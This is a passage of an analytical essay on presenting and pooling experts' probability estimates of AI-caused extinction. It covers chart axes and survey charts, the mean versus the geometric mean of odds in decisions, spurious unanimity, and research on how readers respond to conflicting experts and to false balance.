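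The choice of axis can reverse a comparison of polarisation. Two equal camps at 30% and 70% are 40 times as polarised as two equal camps at 0.01% and 1% when measured in percentage points, but in log odds the second pair is nearly three times as polarised as the first. A published polarisation index should come with its axis and grouping rule, and it can't replace a chart of the answers.

### The charts that ESPAI and the XPT produced

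ESPAI's best-known chart has a thin vertical bar for each respondent, with colours showing how that person divided 100% among the outlook question's five outcomes. Readers can therefore distinguish one person who hedges between very good and very bad outcomes from two people who are sure of opposite ones. Grace drew an early version, covering 355 researchers, in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017).

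The order of the bars affects what readers can learn from them. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) sorts the 2022 answers by the probability of an extremely bad outcome. The edge of the colour for that outcome forms a cumulative curve turned on its side, so readers can see how many people gave 10% or more. A second version sorts the same people by overall optimism, and Grace and colleagues chose that order for their chart of 800 answers from 2023. This order makes the general range of views clearer but scatters the high estimates of disaster among the low ones.

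The chart sorted by the worst outcome showed that the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The median stayed at 5%. The chart is less useful for tiny probabilities because its scale is linear, so 1% takes up half a millimetre on a bar 5 cm tall. AI Impacts also warns that its software may have distorted the widths of some bars or left some out.

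In September 2026, Shendruk redrew the XPT's chart of extinction estimates for the newsletter Not-Ship, with separate medians for each group. The chart's "pseudo-log" axis gives more space to estimates between 1% and 10%, according to a note. Such an axis is nearly linear close to zero and logarithmic further out, so it can include estimates of exactly 0%. R's scales package, for example, places an estimate of x% at a distance from zero proportional to asinh(x/2), which is close to x/2 for small x and to ln x for large x.

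With that formula, the stretch from 1% to 10% takes up 4 cm of a 10 cm axis instead of 0.9 cm, which separates the superforecasters' median from the AI experts'. But 0.0001% and 0.1% are only about a millimetre apart, so most of the variation among the skeptics is still hard to see. Shendruk also writes that answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. That range is accurate but doesn't show how many people answered near either end.

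Some charts in the tournament's report cut off the highest estimates. In the comments under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader took 10% to be the superforecasters' highest estimate of extinction through AI by 2030. A member of the tournament team replied that the axis stopped just above the 95th percentile of all participants, and that one superforecaster had given 21.9% in the first stage. The median was 0.0001%. A footnote explained the cut-off, but an arrow at the edge of the chart labelled with the missing value would have prevented the mistake.

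### How people read the charts

Experiments mostly support showing individual forecasts. Zou and colleagues recruited 480 Americans and analysed answers from 440. Each person saw climate forecasts drawn either as bands around a median or as 22 or 9 individual lines. Some sets of forecasts formed a bell curve, some were spread evenly, and some had two humps. The largest effect was for evenly spread forecasts. People were 64 percentage points more likely to recognise that shape from 22 lines than from a 95% band with a 50% band inside it (95% credible interval 43 to 81 points).

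People who saw bands often assumed the forecasts formed a bell curve even when they didn't. For two-humped forecasts, 22 lines worked better than bands when people judged the chart as a whole, but the advantage was uncertain when they judged a single year. Nine lines were no better than bands for that task, so showing only a few representative forecasts can hide a split.

A second experiment, with answers from 796 people, tested the effect of fading the less typical forecasts. People were less likely to accept the most extreme lines as a realistic upper limit when those lines were faint. In one comparison of two-humped forecasts, the difference was 23 points. Only 2% of participants said they couldn't see the faintest lines. A chart of AI risk should therefore fade its outliers only if the designer wants readers to discount them.

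These results may overstate the advantage of individual lines, because the answer options for one question looked like the line charts. The results also come from forecasts of temperature over time, not probabilities of extinction.

*Comparing Overlapping Data Distributions Using Visualization* (2023) found that people compared overlapping groups less accurately with detailed charts (histograms, dot plots and strips) than with box plots and idealised bell curves. Marking each group's median on a dot chart might help. In *DataRecycle* (2026), a cumulative chart worked better than density curves for estimating the probability above a threshold and for finding the cluster with the most weight. The study had only 12 participants, but the result makes sense because reading a height is easier than judging an area under a curve.

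Quantile dot plots need an explanation. Pilot participants in *From Delays to Densities* (2024) didn't know what the plots were, but found them more concrete than density plots once these were explained. *Croissant Charts* (2026) found that some people read each dot as a separate probability. That mistake is especially likely when the axis also shows probabilities, since a dot at 20% could seem to mean that 20% of people hold some view.

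Hypothetical outcome plots animate possible outcomes one at a time. *Fitting Bell Curves to Data Distributions using Visualization* (2023) notes that these plots outperformed violin plots and error bars in earlier research. The experiment behind that finding tested whether people could judge which quantity would be larger, which is a different task from spotting two camps. If survey answers were animated this way, readers would have to remember earlier answers to notice a gap between the camps.

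### A default chart

For most surveys of AI risk, the best default is a chart with one dot per respondent on a log-odds axis. The dots show gaps and outliers without smoothing, and the axis separates 0.01% from 1% without compressing the estimates near 100%. Each kind of respondent should have a separate row with a small mark at the median. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% belong in labelled columns at the ends of the axis.

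Many readers won't be used to a log-odds axis, so its labels should give percentages and, at the low end, odds such as "1 in 1,000". If nearly all answers lie between 10% and 90%, a linear axis is simpler and shows almost as much detail. With thousands of respondents, each dot can stand for ten people, or a cumulative curve can replace the dots.

The caption should include the exact question, the number of answers, what each dot represents, and the share of answers above a few fixed values. For the 40 forecasters, it could say that half put the risk at 0.3% or less and the other half put it at 10% or more.

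## The case for giving one number, and how readers take disagreement

A chart of 40 estimates shows how opinion divides, but officials often ask for a single figure, and there is a good argument for giving them one. An official must either approve or reject a safety rule, and under certain assumptions, the spread of the estimates makes no difference to which they should choose.

### Why a decision-maker might need only the mean

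Suppose an official gives each expert a fixed weight, the chance that this expert's estimate is the right one, and wants the best expected result. The official can do nothing or buy a measure that cuts the risk by a fraction r and costs a fraction c of what is at stake. If the risk is p, the net benefit of buying is rp − c. With estimates pᵢ and weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the expected net benefit is

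Σ wᵢ(rpᵢ − c) = r Σ wᵢpᵢ − c.

The right-hand side depends on the estimates only through their weighted mean. Ten forecasters who all say 10% therefore give the official practically the same reason to buy as ten who are split evenly between 0.1% and 20%. Analysing each expert's numbers separately, as Keith advises, leads to the same choice if the official then averages the results, though it also shows which experts would object.

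This is an argument for the mean in particular. The geometric mean of odds rests on different assumptions.

Averages also tend to be more accurate than the people behind them. The median forecast in the XPT did better on short-range questions than a typical participant, and under the Brier score part of this advantage is guaranteed. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average of (pᵢ − x)² = (p̄ − x)² + variance of the pᵢ.

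The left-hand side is the forecasters' average penalty, and (p̄ − x)² is the penalty for their mean forecast, so the mean forecast can't do worse than the forecasters do on average.

A group's mean forecast can still do worse than most of its members' forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, the split group's mean gets a penalty of 0.0101, compared with 0.000001 for the low camp and 0.04 for the high camp. If humanity dies out, the mean gets 0.81, the low camp 0.998 and the high camp 0.64. Either way, five of the ten forecasters beat the mean. With two equal camps, the mean's penalty always falls between those of the right camp and the wrong one.

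The remaining argument for pooling is that readers who get a list of estimates will pick the expert they like. *New Publication in "British Journal of Psychology"* (Turhan, 2025) describes a study in three countries in which people preferred and accepted climate statements that matched their existing beliefs, a tendency that grew over time. People who argued about the origin of COVID-19 similarly favored the intelligence agencies that agreed with them.

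The climate study is only indirect evidence, because its participants judged statements about climate change rather than probabilities from named experts. Giving a pooled figure also only partly prevents people from picking among estimates. AI Impacts published several pooled figures from the same survey, and people picked among those too.

### When disagreement changes the choice

Suppose five of the ten forecasters put the risk at 0.1% and the other five at 20%, and a measure that would halve the risk costs 2% of what is at stake. The measure is worth buying only if the risk is above 4%. An official who uses the mean of the forecasts, 10.05%, expects it to save about 5% of what is at stake, and should buy it. The geometric mean of odds gives a risk of 1.6%, so an official who uses that expects to save about 0.8% and should not buy it. Of the forecasters themselves, only the five at 20%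 would buy it.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even risk | Low camp (0.1%) | Geometric mean of odds (1.6%) | Mean (10.05%) | High camp (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 0.5% | 1% | Don't | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 2% | 4% | Don't | Don't | Buy | Buy |
| 8% | 16% | Don't | Don't | Don't | Buy |
| 12% | 24% | Don't | Don't | Don't | Don't |

All ten would buy the measure at a cost of 0.01%, although their risk estimates differ by a factor of 200, and none would buy it at 12%. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the break-even risk lies between 0.1% and 20%, which for this measure means a cost between 0.05% and 10%. The choice between the two pooling rules matters in a narrower range, from about 0.8% to 5%.

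Readers with a particular decision in mind can work out the break-even risk and count the forecasters above and below it, but to do so they need the individual answers, or at least a cumulative curve. A published mean is enough only for readers who accept how the compiler weighted the forecasts.

The agreement at 0.01% is less secure than it looks in the table, because it rests on the assumption that everyone accepts that the measure would halve the risk. Someone in the low camp who thought it would remove only a twentieth of the risk would expect a benefit of 0.005%, half the measure's cost.

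### Disputed weights and the value of finding out

The mean of 10.05% gives each camp half the weight, but each camp would presumably give the other much less.

An official can sometimes avoid that argument by working backwards. If w is the weight on the high camp, the measure that costs 2% is worth buying when

20w + 0.1(1 − w) > 4,

or when w is above 19.6%. People who think the high camp has a 30% chance of being right and people who think it has a 70% chance would make the same choice. A skeptic who gives it 10% arrives at a mean of 2.1% and wouldn't buy. For the measure that costs 8%, the high camp would need a weight of about 80%.

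The weights also can't stay fixed when evidence arrives. If a discovery is five times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when none is, all ten forecasters multiply their odds by five under Bayes' rule. This moves the low camp from 0.1% to 0.5% and the high camp from 20% to 55.6%. With the same weights, the new estimates average 28.0%, but an official who starts with the pooled 10.05% and multiplies those odds by five gets 35.8%.

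The two results differ because the high camp thought such a discovery more likely. The discovery should therefore raise that camp's chance of being right from 50% to about 64%, and with that weight the average is also 35.8%. The geometric mean of odds doesn't have this problem, since it moves from 1.6% to 7.3% whether one pools the forecasts before or after the discovery. Someone who publishes a running average of AI forecasts with constant weights is therefore ignoring some of the evidence about which forecasters are right.

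The mean also leaves out how much it would be worth to learn more before deciding. Suppose one of the two camps is right, each has an even chance, and research could reveal which. An official who buys the 2% measure straight away faces an expected loss of 10.05%/2 + 2%, or 7.03% of what is at stake. After the research, the official would buy only if the high camp turned out to be right. The expected loss would then be

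½ × 0.1% + ½ × (10% + 2%) = 6.05%.

The research is worth the difference, which is nearly 1% of everything at stake and about half the cost of the measure. The research would be worth nothing for the measure that costs 0.01%, because the official would buy that measure whatever the research found.

Research that shifts opinion only slightly could also be worth nothing. If a study moved the weight on the high camp from 50% to 45% or 55%, the mean would be 9.1% or 11.0%, and the official would buy the measure either way. The forecasters in the 2023 debate expected even their best crux to close only about 5% of the gap between them, so it is hard to imagine a single study identifying the right camp.

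A wide spread of estimates is weak evidence that more research would be useful, but readers who see only the mean don't get that evidence. Sometimes decision-makers have a real choice between acting now and waiting to learn more, as Obama did when his advisers disagreed about whether bin Laden was in Abbottabad.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

One alternative to reporting probabilities is to look for policies that all sides favour, since cheap measures can win everyone's support. This approach relies on what economists call the Pareto principle: if every member of a society prefers one option to another, so should the society. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that a shared preference has no authority if people hold it for different reasons. He calls this "spurious unanimity", and it can occur even when each person has perfectly good reasons,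 because those reasons can conflict with everyone else's. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

An invented example works the same way. A law would require a licence to develop advanced AI, and it will either protect large companies from competition or slow the whole industry down. The head of a large company and a campaigner for slower progress each compare the law with the present situation, which they both value at 0.

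| | Chance it protects large companies | Value if it does | Value if it slows the industry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head | 90% | +1 | −3 | +0.6 |
| Campaigner | 10% | −3 | +1 | +0.6 |

Both support the law because their disagreements about what it will do and what they want it to do cancel out. If they averaged their beliefs, each would put the chance that it protects large companies at 50% and expect a value of −1. Whatever the law does, one of them gains 1 and the other loses 3.

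Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, proposed a narrower principle, under which society has to follow a unanimous preference only when the choice depends on probabilities that everyone shares. They proved that under this rule society's probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its values are a weighted sum of their values. The unrestricted principle conflicts with this averaging. In the licensing example, both people favour the law, but it has a negative value when their beliefs are combined separately from their values.

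Spurious unanimity is a good reason to distrust a list of endorsements, but the theorem makes it an awkward objection to pooling, because the usual repair produces a weighted mean of probabilities, which is itself a form of pooling. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the dispute over them remains.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest another test, in which everyone must prefer the option and some single belief must also justify it for all of them. The licensing law fails because the company head gains only if the chance that it protects large companies is above 75%, and the campaigner gains only if that chance is below 25%. The measure that sacrifices 0.01% of what is at stake to halve the risk of extinction passes, because any shared estimate of the risk above 0.02% would justify it for all ten forecasters. Skeptical and concerned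 people can therefore genuinely agree on a precaution that sacrifices little, provided they also agree on what it does.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises an objection to the 2004 theorem. People who share a probability may still know different things, and the narrower principle can then require a choice that all of them would reject if they pooled what they know. Suppose a machine's fault must be in part A, B or C. One engineer has ruled out A and gives B and C 50% each. Another has ruled out B and gives A and C 50% each. Both put C at 50%, so the average is 50%, and neither would pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays a pound if the fault is in C. If they pooled what they know, both would buy the ticket, because they would know that the fault is in C.

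Averaging fails here because each engineer has private evidence, which forecasters of AI extinction mostly lack.

Asking people for ranges instead of single probabilities wouldn't remove the difficulty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting people's tastes even if everyone holds the same set of possible probabilities.

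### Experts who contradict each other and experts who are vague

Two experts can leave a reader equally unsure in different ways. They might both say that a medicine works for somewhere between 30% and 70% of patients, or one might say 30% and the other 70%. Psychologists call the first case ambiguous and the second conflicting.

In three studies, Smithson (1999, *Conflict aversion*) found that people generally preferred ambiguous sources to conflicting ones. The preference was marked when the outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad, and they preferred conflicting sources when a bad outcome was highly probable. In every version, they thought conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that people may suspect that experts who disagree can't all be trustworthy, and may also dislike having to disagree with at least one of them.

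In more recent experiments, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, showed 100 British and American adults two online bloggers' estimates about a medicine, a gamble, a stock and a pair of headphones. People rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when both said 30% to 70%, but at 24 when one said 30% and the other said 70%.

Participants also chose between each option and one with a known chance of success. On average, they treated the option with the shared range as equal to a known chance of 45%, and the option with conflicting estimates as equal to 38%. The midpoint was 50% in both cases.

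A second experiment, with 195 people, used only the medicine and varied who was speaking.

| Credibility out of 100 | Both say 30–70% | One says 30%, the other 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 62 | 51 |
| Bloggers | 49 | 38 |
| Politicians | 41 | 26 |

Two doctors who contradicted each other did about as well as two bloggers who agreed. 36% of participants found the conflicting sources at least as credible as the ambiguous ones, so seeing conflicting sources as less credible is common but far from universal. In a third experiment, Zhu and colleagues offset the loss of credibility, and the conflict then lowered people's preferences less.

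Public arguments about p(doom) resemble the conflicting condition, since named people give precise and very different figures. If one person says 0.1% and another says 20%, a publisher could protect both people's credibility by reporting a range of 0.1% to 20%, but that would suggest that both were unsure where in the range the answer lies, when each gave a precise figure. It would be more honest to explain why they disagree, for instance by saying that there is little evidence and that they start from different assumptions.

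### What insurers charged

In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 American insurance professionals, nearly two thirds of them actuaries, to set premiums for a house that would suffer $100,000 of insured damage in a flood, hurricane or fire. Two risk-modelling firms estimated the annual probability of each hazard. Each participant saw all three hazards, each with a different kind of estimate.

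| What the two firms said | Average one-year premium | Compared with agreement on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | $1,281 | |
| Both say 0.5% to 2% | $1,596 | 25% higher |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | 30% higher |

American insurers charged more when the probability was unclear, but the difference between their premiums for conflicting and vague estimates was not statistically significant. Conflicting estimates led to somewhat higher premiums for floods and hurricanes, though not significantly so, and to lower premiums for fires. An earlier study by Cabantous had found that French actuaries charged more for conflicting estimates than for vague ones.

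Cabantous and colleagues attribute the higher premiums to a dislike of ambiguity, but averaging would produce much the same result. The mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who pooled the two estimates would charge 25% more than for a 1% risk.

The paper tests for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but the accepted version uses an expected loss of $1,125 for the unclear cases. The correct figure is $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000). With that correction, the average surcharge above the expected loss is $632 when the firms agree, $857 when they are vague and $823 when they conflict. Some aversion seems to remain, but less than the paper reports. With either figure, the insurers behaved more as if they were averaging the experts' estimates than picking a favourite expert.

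Participants judged the firms differently depending on the hazard. For fires, 72% found something unusual about conflicting estimates, while only 15% found something unusual about agreement on 1%. For hurricanes, where forecasts depend on climate models, 52% found the agreement unusual. Extinction from AI is surely closer to hurricanes than to house fires in this respect. Readers who know how little data there is may be less shocked by a wide spread of estimates than readers who expect experts to have the answer.

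### Disagreement in science news

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications that reported 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Each experiment compared people who read a scientific message that included uncertainty with people who read a version without it. Reporting disagreement among scientists never had a positive overall effect, and it accounted for most of the negative effects. Uncertainty given as numbers, such as a probability or an error range, had either positive effects or none.

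This doesn't show that journalists should print the median with an error bar and leave out the dissenters. In the review, "negative" means that readers believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. That is a bad result for a message about vaccines that scientists overwhelmingly support, but it may be the right response to "experts put the risk of extinction at 5%", because a reader who learns that the answers run from nearly zero to nearly certain ought to rely less on the 5%. Gustafson and Rice also left out experiments that tested how well people understood a message, so their review can't show whether mentioning disagreement makes readers better informed.

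The damage also seems small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and estimated that disagreement lowered ratings of a message by 0.12 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 55% of people who read about a disagreement would rate the message below the average for other readers, compared with 50% if disagreement had no effect. The effects on the bloggers' credibility were roughly seven times as large, probably because participants knew almost nothing about the bloggers except that they contradicted each other.

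The effect of reporting disagreement also depends on the topic. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) describes an experiment in which 2,247 Americans read findings on climate change, dangerous machinery or labels for genetically modified food. Scientific disagreement had some negative effects for climate change but none for the other two. Americans had argued about climate change for decades, so it isn't obvious which of the three topics AI risk most resembles.

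People's existing opinions shape what they take from a disagreement. In one of the reviewed studies, a message about scientists' disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed, which fits the fear that readers will pick the side they like. But in another study, on climate change and gun control, people also interpreted numerical ranges to suit their worldview, so replacing named experts with a range doesn't prevent this bias.

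### False balance

A report can exaggerate a disagreement as well as hide it. Journalists create false balance when they give a small minority the same prominence as everyone else, which leads readers to think the field is evenly split. Gustafson and Rice describe experiments in which news about uncertainty over vaccine safety made people doubt vaccines more and believe more strongly that scientists disagreed. In a 2015 study by Clarke and colleagues, readers who were given a caveat and told which view the evidence favored became more certain that scientists agreed.

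In debates about AI risk, two minorities can draw attention away from the views in between. A debate between Yampolskiy, at 99%, and LeCun, at effectively zero, would make the field look split into two camps and leave most people with views between theirs unrepresented. In ESPAI's 2022 round, only 9% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 50% or more.

Leaving out group sizes can change a decision. "Some forecasters say 0.1% and others say 20%" could describe five people at each figure, or nine at 0.1% and one at 20%. The mean is 10.05% in the first case and 2.09% in the second, so an official using the mean would buy the measure that costs 2% only in the first case.

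A bare range has the same fault, because readers are likely to assume the truth lies in the middle. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, reanalysed a study in 24 countries that asked people for the lowest, highest and best percentage to match phrases such as "very likely". In about 75% of cases, the best percentage was less than five points from the midpoint of the other two. A reader who does the same with "0.1% to 20%" will settle near 10%, even if nine out of ten forecasters said 0.1%.

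"Nine of the ten said 0.1% and one said 20%" takes no more room and prevents both mistakes. The group sizes need some explanation when they depend on whom the organisers invited, as in the XPT. A minority can also know more than the majority, as the Energy Department did about Iraq's aluminium tubes, so it helps to say who the dissenters are.

Reporting the exact share of experts who agree won't persuade everyone. Landrum and Slater, in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, describe researchers' sometimes heated dispute over how to test whether telling people the level of scientific agreement changes their minds. Gustafson and Rice cite an experiment on environmental policy in which Aklin and Urpelainen told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed. Higher figures increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who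 didn't, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion to them.
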